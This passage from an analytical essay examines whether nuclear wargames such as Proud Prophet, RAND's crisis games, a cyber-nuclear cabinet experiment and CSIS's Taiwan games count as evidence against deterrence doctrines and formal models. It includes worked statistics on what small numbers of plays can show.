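| 6 | Both sides moved up to theatre nuclear weapons, which can reach targets across a whole region. They badly damaged ports and bridges in Western and Central Europe, especially in Poland. | Deliberate escalation |
| 7 | Both sides used strategic nuclear weapons against military targets. Nearby cities suffered too. The war spread to Alaska, Hawaii and American allies in Asia. | Deliberate escalation |
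| 8 | Weinberger ordered massive strikes. | General nuclear response |

Step 5 is the most interesting because both sides went on to larger weapons at a good moment for deliberate escalation to produce a ceasefire. NATO had fired its shells to halt the breakthrough, and the front had stopped moving. Red had answered a small strike with a small strike, and each side had shown that it would use nuclear weapons but was still limiting them.

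Jones says that both sides used a hotline at the time to explain what they were doing, but neither trusted the other. In 1964 Averch and Lavin had blamed some of the escalation in RAND's games on rules that left the teams with few ways to communicate. The direct line in Proud Prophet did not prevent escalation, but it was no substitute for an ambassador or a private envoy whom the other side already knew, and it is hard to reassure a government while firing nuclear weapons at its troops.

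Jones puts the final toll at half a billion deaths, which is roughly the combined population of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983, and more than that of Western Europe and Poland. If the figure and the sequence are both right, most of the deaths must therefore have followed the last order. Somebody calculated the toll by deciding which targets the weapons hit and how many people each one killed. It shows how bad the organisers thought a general exchange would be, but it is not evidence about whether leaders would start one.

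Jones can't be quite right that the continental United States and the European part of the Soviet Union remained untouched before the last step. The earlier targets he names include a naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad, both in the European Soviet Union. He may mean that nobody had yet attacked the main Soviet territory further east.

### Three storytellers and a censored report

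The Defense Department has declassified the after-action report on Proud Prophet, which describes its conclusions as tentative, but censors blacked out the course of play and most of the findings. The familiar story of the game therefore comes mainly from three later accounts, which Jones names as his principal sources. The political scientist Paul Bracken, who served as a chronicler of the game, described it in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). Karber gave an interview to the Polish scholar Albert Świdziński in 2022, and Langewiesche wrote a long article for the *New York Times*.

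Bracken and Karber witnessed the game, which makes their accounts valuable, but both were recalling it decades later, and Karber had helped create it. Langewiesche was not there, and if he took a detail from Karber, its appearance in both accounts does not confirm it. Jones's article adds another retelling, so a scene that appears in several places may still come from one person's memory.

The accounts differ on how Red responded to NATO's limited strikes, which matters for NATO's strategy. In Bracken's book, Red responded with an enormous salvo at the United States, which then replied in kind. Jones also cites Karber as saying that the Soviet side answered with massive retaliation. But in Jones's reconstruction, Red's first nuclear reply matched NATO's, the two sides escalated together through two more levels, and Weinberger ordered the last step.

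If Red answered a few shells with a massive attack, NATO's planners had misjudged how this Red team would react to any nuclear strike. If Red matched NATO step by step, the planners were partly right about the first reply but wrong about where the exchange would end, and Weinberger would also bear much of the responsibility for that ending. The versions could both be true if Karber was describing Red's later, heavier strikes, but this can probably be checked only in the censored passages.

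Popular accounts go further. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An interview with Annie Jacobsen*, Jacobsen, a journalist who wrote a book on nuclear war, said that "no matter how it begins, it ends in nuclear apocalypse". The Bulletin's explanatory note called Proud Prophet a series of war games. The blog post *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end* reproduces a passage from her book, which says that over two weeks the war ended the same way "in every simulated scenario", with and without China, and with and without Britain. The passage puts the death toll from the opening salvo alone at half a billion, with starvation to follow.

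Jones describes a single war on one timeline. The idea of a series may have come from the trial simulation and the mobilisation game that preceded the main event, or the players may have explored variations that Jones doesn't mention. Several independent plays that started differently and ended the same way would be much stronger evidence than one play. Until someone produces a record of any others, it is safer to treat Proud Prophet as one game that ended in a general nuclear war.

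### What the game contradicted

Proud Prophet most clearly contradicted the expectation that a limited nuclear strike would bring a ceasefire. Blue followed NATO's strategy and fired a small number of nuclear weapons, but the fighting continued. Like the bombing of North Vietnam in the SIGMA games, this is evidence against a doctrinal model. Even a player who calculates carefully could easily have gone on fighting.

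In an invented example, each side must choose after the first exchange whether to stop or strike again. If both stop, each gets −10. If one stops while the other strikes, the side that stopped gets −100 and the side that struck gets −30. If both strike, each gets −90.

| | The other side stops | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | −10 | −100 |
| Strike | −30 | −90 |

Both governments prefer a ceasefire to any other outcome. But if a government thinks the chance that the other will stop is q, stopping is worth −10q − 100(1 − q), and striking is worth −30q − 90(1 − q). Stopping is better only if q is above one in three. Two governments that both want the war to end will therefore keep striking if each thinks the chance that the other will stop is lower than that. This fits Jones's account, in which neither side's leaders wanted a nuclear war or believed what the other side told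 them on the hotline.

The example also shows that NATO's planners had considered whether a nuclear strike would frighten Soviet leaders, but not that those leaders would also need some reason to believe NATO would stop when they did. A strike may make them more afraid while reducing their trust in NATO.

The game provides much less clear evidence about the Soviet Union, because Red, the Soviet side, was again a team of Americans. Its behaviour can't show that the American interpretation of Soviet plans was right. Jones nonetheless concludes that American participants had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, because Red did not react as they had expected.

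The game may have revealed a disagreement inside the American government. The people who knew Soviet war plans best apparently expected heavy retaliation, while NATO's strategy relied on Moscow backing down. These experts wrote intelligence assessments and others wrote the war plans, so the two groups could have worked for years without noticing the conflict. Having them play against each other was a good way to find it, and the finding would be useful even if Red had misread Moscow, because planners would at least have to explain why they disagreed with their own side's experts.

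According to Jones, the after-action report warned that a team can easily misread a signal that its sender thought was obvious. Jones also says that the players had too little time to collect information and could not judge the other side's intentions accurately. As in the Berlin games, a misreading between two American teams would be stronger evidence than a successful exchange. But to establish that misreading caused the escalation, we would need the uncensored moves to show which signals were misread and how. In the example above, the two governments would have kept firing even if they had understood each other perfectly on everything except the question of trust.

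Weinberger reportedly ordered Blue to launch nuclear strikes at two decisive points. In the games Pauly studied, the most common reason players gave for holding back was fear of retaliation, which should have been at least as strong in 1983. But Blue was facing defeat in Europe, where the United States had promised for decades to use nuclear weapons if necessary, while many of the earlier games concerned minor crises or distant countries.

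The purpose of Proud Prophet may have mattered as much. The organisers wanted to test existing plans, so Blue worked from them. Jones concludes that decision-makers followed doctrine without questioning its consequences. If Weinberger was trying out MC 14/3 to see where it led, his orders are strong evidence about MC 14/3 but weak evidence about what he would have done in a real war.

### Whether nuclear war can stay limited at all

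The broadest conclusion people draw from Proud Prophet is that nobody can control a nuclear war once it starts. Costlow (2023) argues against this in *Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, though he does not predict that a nuclear war would stay limited. He wrote the paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, because he thought officials and reporters had focused on reasons to escalate and neglected reasons to stop.

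Costlow finds a gap in the argument that limited nuclear war is impossible. Many people who make this argument also believe that fear of the consequences keeps governments from using nuclear weapons. He asks why that fear should stop restraining leaders after the first explosion, when they have seen what the weapons do. Kahn had predicted similar caution in 1965. Costlow adds that the instinct to survive could lead a frightened leader to look for a way out of the war as well as a way to hit back.

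He also suggests why a leader might respond to a limited strike with restraint. A government that has gained what it wanted may see no benefit in risking that gain in another exchange of strikes. It may also judge that a larger exchange would weaken its bargaining position.

In his view, a nuclear war can stay limited only if each side has working command and control and three further conditions hold. First, both sides must believe that limitation is possible. Second, both must prefer a limited war to a general one. Third, at least one must be able to demonstrate these beliefs credibly to the other. In Jones's account, Proud Prophet seems to have met the second condition but not the third, since the leaders did not want a nuclear war but could not convince each other of their intentions. It is harder to say whether Red believed that limitation was possible. If Red interpreted Soviet plans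 as requiring a massive reply to any nuclear strike, the first condition failed before Blue fired a shell.

This reading of the game is more useful than the claim that escalation is always uncontrollable, because it identifies particular things that went wrong and might go differently with another adversary. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a government can't tell in advance whether the conditions hold. They depend on what the adversary believes and prefers, and the adversary has good reason to misrepresent both. Costlow, who argues that fear should restrain leaders after the first explosion, also has to explain why it did not restrain them in this game. He could reply that players had nothing to fear from imaginary explosions. That is a fair answer, but the same objection applies equally to games in which everyone held back.

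Jones says that the outcome was not unusual and that wargames in 2004 and 2018 ended similarly. This supports his case, but a list of games that ended badly does not show how many ended otherwise, and the Berlin games of 1961 produced no nuclear war. He also cites a 2022 game about Taiwan by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, which found a risk that a conflict with China could go nuclear. That finding concerns how a nuclear war might begin, not whether the two governments could stop it.

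### Able Archer 83

Proud Prophet is easy to confuse with Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November that year, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, show that the organisers had settled much of the nuclear part in advance. Before the exercise began, NATO's supreme commander in Europe decided to reduce the level of nuclear exchange between Blue and Orange, the opposing side. The staff simulated the use of nuclear weapons on the morning of 11 November, and the exercise then ended.

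As in other scripted exercises, the organisers chose the escalation, and the staff could not find out what would happen after the strikes of 11 November. Jones criticises military education for exercises like this, which end when nuclear decisions become most difficult. Proud Prophet continued past that point, and people still discuss it because of what happened after the first shells.

An earlier drill had the same limitation. The National Security Archive's *Ivory Item* (2024) describes a secret conference call on 6 October 1977 in which President Jimmy Carter and senior officials rehearsed a response to a simulated surprise nuclear attack on the United States. Carter, who was more senior than anyone known to have taken part in Proud Prophet, may have authorised a retaliatory launch. But the drill opened with the enemy's attack, so it could only test how the government would respond to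 a nuclear war it had not started.

Able Archer is famous because some historians think Moscow feared the exercise was cover for an attack. The American after-action report raised concerns about "slips of the tongue" in which staff called B-52 bomber flights "strikes", since Soviet eavesdroppers might have wondered what the bombers were doing in a nuclear scenario. If real Soviet officials were alarmed, their reaction would be better evidence of how Moscow read American signals than anything an American Red team could provide.

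That evidence is disputed too. The National Security Archive's *War Scare* (2013) conceded that critics had "some justification" for calling the subject an echo chamber, in which writers relied too heavily on the same few sources. The Archive responded by publishing American and Soviet documents and interviews with former Soviet generals. The literature on Proud Prophet also relies too heavily on a few sources, but historians can't fix this in the same way without the uncensored record of play.

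### Did the game change policy?

Bracken claims that Proud Prophet changed American strategy. As Jones reports it, Weinberger and Vessey found many strategic ideas irresponsible or incompatible with what American forces could do, and immediately rejected them. These included early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the first warhead lands.

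Jones's only source for the claim that the two men lost confidence in the plan is Bracken, who saw the game himself. The after-action report as released does not give the findings or their implications for the real world. The claim is still plausible, because the men had just seen the plan lead to half a billion simulated deaths. The influence of the SIGMA games is better documented. George Ball cited a wargame when he questioned the plan to bomb North Vietnam in 1964, so a historian can show that the game was at least part of the debate.

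Published policy also changed less than Bracken's account suggests. MC 14/3 remained NATO's strategy until 1991, and NATO never gave up the option of using nuclear weapons first. Thirty years after the game, the Obama administration still directed the armed forces, in public guidance, to keep the ability to launch while under attack. These documents don't refute Bracken, because a government may stop believing in an option long before removing it from its plans, and an alliance of more than a dozen countries can't rewrite its strategy whenever one defense secretary changes his mind. But they rule out the simplest version of the story, in which the United States abandoned early use and prompt launch in 1983.

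Costlow lists Weinberger, Schlesinger and Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, as officials who disagreed about how likely a nuclear war was to stay limited but agreed that the United States must try to limit one. This is compatible with a narrower claim, that the game made Weinberger less hopeful about limited strikes but did not persuade him to give up the option. A president might still want an option between surrender and a general exchange, even one that was unlikely to work. Bracken has also described the lesson more modestly. Jones quotes him as saying that Weinberger learned the country was "woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis" because its leaders did not understand how one would develop. Weinberger could have responded to that lesson by improving crisis planning without changing the nuclear options.

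Other events could explain a change in the administration's attitude. In a radio address in April 1982, more than a year before Proud Prophet began, Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The softer language therefore can't have started with the game, although the secret plan reported by Playboy shows that military planning could differ from public language.

The war scare came a few months after the game. The National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* presents a top-secret American review that found relations with the Soviet Union had been on a "hair trigger" in 1983. Reagan called the events "really scary". If his administration became more cautious in 1984, the possibility that Soviet leaders had expected a real attack explains this at least as well as a game most officials had never heard of. The two may also have reinforced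 each other, since a secretary who had seen a simulated war run out of control would have had more reason to take the Soviet alarm seriously.

The dates could help separate the game's influence from Able Archer's. The game began on 13 June and ended seven weeks later, at the start of August, and Able Archer began on 7 November. If Weinberger issued an order in the three months between them that withdrew a nuclear option, or told planners to stop assuming a Soviet ceasefire, it would be good evidence for Bracken's account, especially if it mentioned the game. An order from the following year would be much harder to attribute.

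## When a game counts as evidence against a model

George Ball cited a SIGMA game against the bombing of North Vietnam, and Annie Jacobsen cites Proud Prophet against the idea that a nuclear war could stay limited. They make the same argument. Officials had a model that led them to expect one result, people played the crisis out and got another, so the model is wrong. The argument needs four premises:

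1. The model implied a definite result in the scenario that the teams played.
2. The players' choices produced the different result, and the rules or the control team did not.
3. Real leaders would have chosen as the players did.
4. The organisers ran enough plays to support the claim.

None of the Cold War crisis games clearly satisfies all four, but some claims need fewer of them than others.

### What the model implied

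A formal model makes no prediction until someone fills in its numbers, and players in a crisis game make their own estimates of those numbers. In the invented crisis between North and South, North yields at the third step because it thinks South has a 20 per cent chance of yielding at any given step. If y is that chance, North should yield once the risk of war exceeds y/[5(1 − y)]. The result therefore depends heavily on y, even when the payoffs stay the same.

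| North's estimate of the chance that South yields | Risk of war at which North gives up | What North does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | Yields at step 2 |
| 20% | 5% | Yields at step 3 |
| 40% | 13.3% | Holds on through all four steps |

A team that played North and never yielded may still have done what the model implies, if it thought South was likely to yield. To find out whether the team's play was evidence against the model, the organisers would have to ask it at every step how likely it thought South was to yield, and write down the answer before anyone knew what South had done. Few Cold War organisers did anything like this.

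A defender of the model can therefore explain away almost any result by supposing that the players had unusual beliefs. But if the model fits both teams that yield and teams that don't, then the many cautious teams in the Berlin games and at MIT did not confirm it.

Modellers also disagree about which game the governments in a crisis are playing. Zagare's *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2014) compares explanations of that crisis in the styles of Schelling, Nigel Howard and Steven Brams. A model's predictions depend on its definition of a rational solution and its assumptions about what each government knew. A single wargame can therefore test only one model, with stated payoffs and information.

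Doctrines are easier to test. NATO's planners expected a small nuclear strike to bring a ceasefire, and we can see that it did not in the game without knowing Red's private beliefs. But MC 14/3 did not fix the size of the strike, so a supporter could still say that Blue fired too few shells or too many. That is a fair reply to one failure, but a supporter who gives it after every failure is no longer making a prediction.

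### Who produced the result

In free play, the result depends partly on the umpires. William Jones, who had worked on these games at RAND since the mid-1950s, admitted in *On Free-Form Gaming* (1985) that such gaming is "peculiarly reflective" of the organiser's view of the problem. He is not the Jones who reconstructed Proud Prophet.

People who want evidence from a game can thus get the umpire's opinion instead. Averch and Lavin conceded this about RAND's European exercises. LeMay made this kind of complaint about the SIGMA umpires, and War on the Rocks reports that Blue and the control team were still arguing about the air campaign in 1966.

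As the usual reply points out, players choose their own orders no matter who decides the results, so the orders can still count as evidence. When Weinberger reportedly ordered nuclear artillery fire in Proud Prophet, the choice was his. But he made it because the Warsaw Pact was breaking through, and the umpires had at least helped decide that it would. His order is therefore evidence that an American leader facing a breakthrough might use nuclear weapons, but not that a war in Europe would have produced a breakthrough.

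Designers sometimes write the nuclear strike into the scenario, which makes it easy to separate their choices from the players'. The Center for a New American Security ran two exercises about a war with China (CNAS 2024). In each, a scripted Chinese nuclear strike hit several American military targets at the end of the first move. China was slightly ahead in one exercise and slightly behind in the other. The teams then had two or three turns of free play, because the organisers wanted to test how well the United States could manage the escalation. These exercises can show something about how American players respond to a Chinese first strike, but not whether China would launch one.

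Fixed rules can also steer players, as the RAND mathematicians' table of losses did by rewarding the side that struck first. An organiser who suspected that the umpires had caused a result could run the same scenario with two separate control teams. If bombing worked under one team and failed under the other, that would show that the players had not caused the difference.

### Whether leaders would have chosen the same

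Some theories make claims about anyone who knows the payoffs, and in testing these it hardly matters that Alchian and Williams were not heads of government. Testing a theory about how Soviet or American leaders will behave requires players who resemble them in some relevant way, which is hard to arrange.

Whether a game counts as evidence against a model depends much on the players' instructions, which differed between POLEX II and the Berlin games. Schelling's *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory* distinguishes between players who act as they believe a country would act and players who act as they believe it ought to act in its own interest. A surprising move under the first instruction is a problem for a doctrine, because the planners' own experts expect something that the planners don't. If players follow the second instruction, a surprising move is more of a problem for a formal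 model. Organisers who let players choose between the two can't be sure whether they have tested the doctrine or the model.

The first instruction also tends to reproduce what everyone already believes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report* describes two games about Taiwan in which the Red players hesitated to depart from China's known posture of using nuclear weapons only in retaliation. Pressure to use nuclear weapons was low in both games, but that may reflect the players' knowledge of the posture and be weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if they were losing a war.

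A better finding from the same games was that two groups of specialists read the same situation in incompatible ways. Blue found it hard to believe that Red would cross the nuclear threshold, while Red was willing to consider a limited strike because it did not expect Blue to reply with a nuclear weapon. An American planner should worry about this mismatch even if no Chinese official thinks like the Red team, because the American plan depends on one of those readings.

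William Jones thought that a game without knowledgeable players was at best training and at worst useless. He was right that ignorant players make poor stand-ins for officials. But people who know a government's plans well may have learned to think in the terms of those plans, which makes them likely to follow the plans in a game. If Blue's players had spent their careers on NATO strategy, they could hardly provide an independent test of it.

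A comparison between two versions of a game can be informative even if the players are much more cautious than real leaders. Their rate of nuclear use will be too low in both versions, but if it rises when the designers add a new weapon, it may rise among leaders too. This still assumes that players and leaders respond to the weapon in the same direction, but that is a weaker assumption than equal caution.

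### What is possible and how often it happens

Thomas Schelling's 1987 essay on war games helps explain why even a few games can count as evidence against a model. *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes his observation that nobody, however rigorous, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". A second person with different plans and worries may do one of those things in the first hour of play.

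A single play of a wargame can show that an overlooked course of events is conceivable. When the allied officials tried out a plan with agreed stages, they ended up arguing about which stage they were in. One game was enough to show that this could happen, and the planners could recognise the danger once they had seen it. To support such a claim, a game only needs to contain a move that a real government could plausibly make. It can seriously weaken a model that left the move out, because a calculation with two options doesn't cover a crisis in which somebody takes a third.

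One play of a game can't show how likely its course of events is. An exact 95 per cent confidence interval shows how much uncertainty remains about the rate at which those events would occur. It excludes any rate at which the chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, or the chance of one at least as low, is under 2.5 per cent.

No team used a nuclear weapon in the four plays of the RAND social scientists' game. If the true rate of nuclear use in such plays is p, the probability of four plays without it is (1 − p)⁴. This falls to 2.5 per cent when p is 1 − 0.025^(1/4), or about 0.60, so with 2.5 per cent as the cutoff, the result fits any rate from zero to about 60 per cent. Proud Prophet was played once and led to nuclear war. The probability of that result is p, so the same cutoff rules out only rates below 2.5 per cent.

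A set the size of Pauly's would narrow the range. Suppose players had used nuclear weapons in 2 games out of 26. The upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer would occur 2.5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)²⁶ + 26p(1 − p)²⁵ + 325p²(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.025

This gives about 25 per cent. The lower limit is about 1 per cent, the value at which two or more would occur 2.5 per cent of the time.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
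|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use in 0 of 4 plays | 0% | 0 to 60% |
| Nuclear use in 2 of 26 plays | 8% | 1 to 25% |
| Nuclear use in 1 of 1 play | 100% | 2.5 to 100% |

The first and last intervals overlap from 2.5 to 60 per cent. Even if the two games had tested the same thing, a single underlying rate could easily have produced both the restraint people remember from the RAND game and the half a billion deaths they remember from Proud Prophet.

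A single play of a wargame can count against a very confident prediction. Suppose a NATO planner thinks a limited strike brings a ceasefire nine times in ten, and a critic thinks it does so three times in ten. A play that ends without a ceasefire has a probability of 10 per cent on the planner's view and 70 per cent on the critic's, so it favours the critic by seven to one. An observer who had thought both views equally likely should now put the chance that the planner is right at one in eight. The play does not refute the planner, who expected one failure in ten. The seven-to-one ratio holds only if the umpires did not cause the failure and the players resembled real leaders.

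All these calculations assume that plays are independent, like tosses of the same coin. RAND's four plays were not, because many of the same people took part. William Jones pointed out that the same players learn from one game to the next, while different players bring different approaches, so neither choice repeats the game under the same conditions.

If every pair of plays has a correlation of r, then n plays give only as much information about the rate as n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.2, chosen for illustration, a set of 26 games is equivalent to 26/6, or a little over four, independent games.

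The intervals also apply only to games, not to real crises. Organisers choose scenarios because they are interesting, so even a thousand independent plays would measure only how often games of that kind end in nuclear use.

### Levine against Schelling and Jones

Three people at RAND argued about much of this in 1964, in drafts they circulated through the internal mail. Robert Levine attacked crisis games as a research tool, and Schelling and William Jones defended them. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine thought in 1991 that the issues were still relevant and republished the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

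Levine had first-hand experience of RAND's games. RAND's memorandum on its three European exercises lists him, along with Ellsberg and Helmer, among the people who took part in at least one of them. Jones was one of the principals throughout the series.

Levine's most interesting objection is that a game can make a merely plausible scenario feel probable to its players. They spend days inside one chain of events, which becomes more real to them than all the chains they never explored. A crisis with four decisions and three options for each can unfold in 81 ways, but the players experience only one. They may overestimate how likely that one was, even if the organisers warned them against doing so.

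Levine also objected to "ersatz history" and "ersatz people". A scenario set some years ahead departs from actual events, and the players differ from the leaders they represent. He thought these two substitutions biased a game enough to spoil it even as a source of hypotheses, the modest use that most defenders fall back on. A hypothesis about how people playing Russians behave in an invented future may not be worth testing.

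His last worry was that readers would rely on game results that had no value as evidence. He wrote that if someone words a result so that it could pass for a confirmed policy conclusion, there is "a substantial chance that it will be so read". Rubel later supported this worry in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, arguing that people can't help gaining knowledge from a game, whatever its purpose, though that knowledge may not be valid. The after-action report on Proud Prophet called its conclusions tentative, but people still cite the game.

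Schelling replied by narrowing the definition of a game to exercises with at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which could see the other's plans, arguments or full information. That excluded many exercises that people called games. It also extended his earlier point about lone analysts to teams, since people who share a plan can't misunderstand it the way two governments misunderstand each other.

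He compared a signal to a drawing with a face hidden in it. The artist can't judge how hard the face is to find, because he put it there and can't stop seeing it, so he has to show the drawing to somebody else. An official who designs a warning shot is in the same position as the artist.

The comparison is a good one, and it also shows that a few plays can refute a claim that a signal is unmistakable but can't establish it. If the first viewer misses the face, the artist knows that it isn't obvious to everyone. If four viewers all find it, as many as 60 per cent of people could still miss it, by the calculation used for the RAND game.

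Jones answered the complaint about ersatz history by recommending that a game start from the current newspapers and add only the equipment that would exist three or four years later. He wrote that the Arab-Israeli conflict would probably still exist in 1970, and that Greece and Turkey would probably still disagree about Cyprus. He didn't claim that such scenarios were perfect, but he could think of worse procedures, such as refighting the last war. He was right about both disputes, as Israel fought its neighbours in 1967 and 1973 and Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974. This is a decent defence of the scenarios, but it doesn't make the players any less ersatz.

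Levine had the stronger argument about evidence, because nothing in Schelling's reply shows how often a misunderstanding would occur. But Schelling had the stronger argument about hypotheses, since people who had not seen the plan could show him that a signal is easy to miss, even if they didn't resemble Soviet leaders in every respect. This defence doesn't justify a three-day crisis game, though. A planner could show the warning shot to a colleague, ask what it meant, and repeat the test with twenty more colleagues by the end of the week.

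Levine's fear about readers is still justified. Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* presents the results of a single exercise as "strong directional evidence" for several conclusions. One is that nuclear escalation could stay below a large-scale strategic exchange. A single play is enough to support that claim if "could" means only that the outcome is possible. Another is that a high-intensity war over Taiwan would create compelling pressure to use nuclear weapons in the region. The exercise was a poor test of that claim because its designers had built the scenario to introduce nuclear escalation three weeks into the war. CNAS's *Avoiding the Brink* (2023), by contrast, claimed only "tentative insights" from two exploratory exercises on much the same subject.

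Even the exchange's arguments about what games can do have been read loosely. Banks's *Admitting What We Know* lists the many uses that writers have attributed to wargames, from producing results to testing hypotheses. It cites the Levine, Schelling and Jones paper for the claim that people use them to "confirm" something, the use Levine most wanted to discourage.

### Games that researchers can run again

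In *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (1971), Martin Shubik, a game theorist, and Garry Brewer called free-form games nonscientific because nobody can replicate them and they yield no tangible research results. They were nearly as critical of games with rigid rules, because players normally can't explore an interesting alternative that the designer left out. Their solution was a one-person computer game with partly rigid rules. It was cheap and simple to run, but it lacked the second centre of decision that Schelling valued most.

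William Jones accepted that free-form games don't allow a rigorous mechanical comparison, but denied that this mattered much to people interested in the substance of a problem. He also proposed a rougher kind of repetition, in which analysts check whether a proposed measure "survives" several games with different players. This is a sensible test for a plan. If NATO's limited strike had failed to stop the war in five games under different umpires, the details of each game would matter less. Those results would not give a failure rate, but few planners would need one to doubt the strike.

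RAND kept trying to build more exact games. *Gaming* (Brewer, 1974) still listed methods of validation among the unsettled questions. *A Design for War Prevention Games* (Kahan, Jones and Darilek, 1985) set out the limits of traditional games and proposed a new design that would use computers to run the game and manage its data. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) described an experimental simulation that met two requirements most crisis games did not meet. It had a system for recording play for later analysis, and its designers could change the value of a key variable and run the game again.

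The second requirement makes it possible to compare plays of a game. If Blue escalates when it has no private channel to Red, and a rerun with a channel ends in a settlement, the lack of a channel may have caused the escalation. Averch and Lavin blamed their rules for some of the escalation in 1964, but there was no rerun to test that explanation. A single rerun isn't enough, since two plays may differ by luck or because the players have learned. Niblack and Kanter offered only tentative hypotheses, and their main conclusions were about the method.

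A different approach is to look for patterns in existing games. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, wants analysts to compare more of them. It holds that games can't predict what will happen but can explain how choices led to an outcome. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) argue in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that such comparisons, including Pauly's, can't support a valid test of statistical significance, because past organisers almost never repeated a scenario exactly.

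SIGNAL, whose designers included Reddie and Goldblum, has three fictional countries, Orange, Green and Purple. Players trade, ally, fight and sometimes use nuclear weapons, and every capability has a defined cost and effect, so no umpire intervenes. The designers wanted to study the effect of tailored nuclear weapons, so they assigned players at random to different starting conditions. By 2022, thousands of people had played in hundreds of games. The designers acknowledged that SIGNAL lacks the immersion of a detailed wargame and the professional policymakers of a seminar game.

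### An experiment with 115 cabinets

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) kept more of the old crisis game. Teams of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State" in a dispute with a nuclear-armed neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in the region and claims it. In the second, the neighbour invades and mobilises its nuclear forces. Teams chose from a list of sixteen actions and wrote down their reasons. In all, 580 people played in 115 teams, at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Thailand.

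The researchers randomly assigned each team one of four starting positions. Some teams had an exploit, a way to hack into the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably leave the neighbour unable to launch. Some had a vulnerability, which meant the neighbour could do the same to them. Others had both or neither.

To make clear what the theory implied, Schneider and colleagues set out what they would expect from each group under each of three theories. Many scholars had argued that a state afraid of losing control of its weapons would be tempted to use them first. If so, the teams with only a vulnerability should have been the most dangerous.

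| Starting position | Put nuclear forces on alert, scenario 1 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The results counted against the theory. No team without an exploit used a nuclear weapon, and many players in the vulnerability-only teams said their weakness made them more restrained. One player doubted whether their nuclear deterrent was real. The danger came from teams that trusted their own hacking too much.

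The pattern of nuclear use is unlikely to be luck. About 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario. If that was nine teams out of a hundred, and half the teams had an exploit, the probability that all nine would have one by chance is less than 1 in 500. The gap in nuclear alerts is much weaker evidence. With about 29 teams in each group, 41 per cent and 28 per cent are roughly twelve teams and eight, a difference that luck could easily produce.

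Larger samples also make the estimated rates more precise. None of the 115 teams chose a nuclear attack in the first scenario, which gives an interval of 0 to about 3 per cent for the true rate, compared with 0 to 60 per cent for RAND's four plays.

In the same experiment, some teams protected themselves from hacking in a way that a planner might have missed, by handing launch authority to lower commanders or to automatic systems. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command system alone, and planned to tell the other side about this order. One team's decision is enough to show that a frightened cabinet might do the same.

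To make the teams comparable, the researchers gave them no opponent and no umpire, and told them that nothing they did in the first scenario would affect the second. This removed the umpire's influence, but also misread signals, tit-for-tat and every other interaction that Schelling thought games were for. The experiment could therefore test what makes a cabinet willing to fire, but not whether two cabinets would stop. Only 16 per cent of the players claimed nuclear expertise, so anyone who applies the results to real leaders also has to assume that hacking would tempt those leaders as it tempted the players.

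### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

The CSIS game on Taiwan, reported in full in *Confronting Armageddon*, falls between the old crisis games and the experiments, with opposing teams and a detailed war. Cancian and Heginbotham write in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* that CSIS and MIT added nuclear weapons to an existing wargame and ran it fifteen times. According to the MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games*, twenty experts played the American, Chinese and Japanese military commands in two of the fifteen games, which the organisers ran at Endicott House, where Bloomfield had held POLEX I in 1958.

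Cancian and Heginbotham found that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when a Chinese team's invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. American diplomacy did much more than nuclear brinkmanship to dissuade such a team from using them. Fifteen plays of the game support these claims about the conditions for nuclear use better than one would, because a single team's choice might only reflect a reckless member.

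CSIS was wise not to estimate how likely nuclear use was, because the counts are too small to support a precise estimate. The Free Press Journal's *US Nuclear Expansion Unlikely To Deter China* reports that the American team used nuclear weapons first in only one of the fifteen plays. Even if the plays were independent, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate would run from 0.2 to 32 per cent.

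The Taipei Times (2024) notes that the United States won decisively in the previous year's exercise, which did not allow nuclear weapons. In the nuclear version, Chinese forces withdrew from Taiwan in five of fifteen plays, and complete victory was impossible once anyone had used a nuclear weapon. A planner who relied on the earlier game would have had a badly incomplete picture of the war. But the comparison is rough. Players were not randomly assigned to the two versions, so the whole difference can't safely be attributed to nuclear weapons.

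The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* uses the fifteen plays to argue that the current American arsenal is sufficient, because the Chinese teams did not consider American nuclear superiority in their calculations about deterrence. The plays are reasonable evidence against the view that superiority must impress any competent planner, since several competent planners ignored it. They are weaker evidence of what Beijing would do, because political leaders would make that decision and may see the American arsenal quite differently.

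CSIS's *Wargaming and Scenarios* page lists a July 2025 sequel, *Lights Out?*, by Cancian, Heginbotham and Mark Cancian, which applies the method to a different kind of war, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Testing whether desperate Chinese teams would again be the most tempted to use nuclear weapons would require rerunning the invasion game with new players and a different control team.

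## Whether the games changed the formal models

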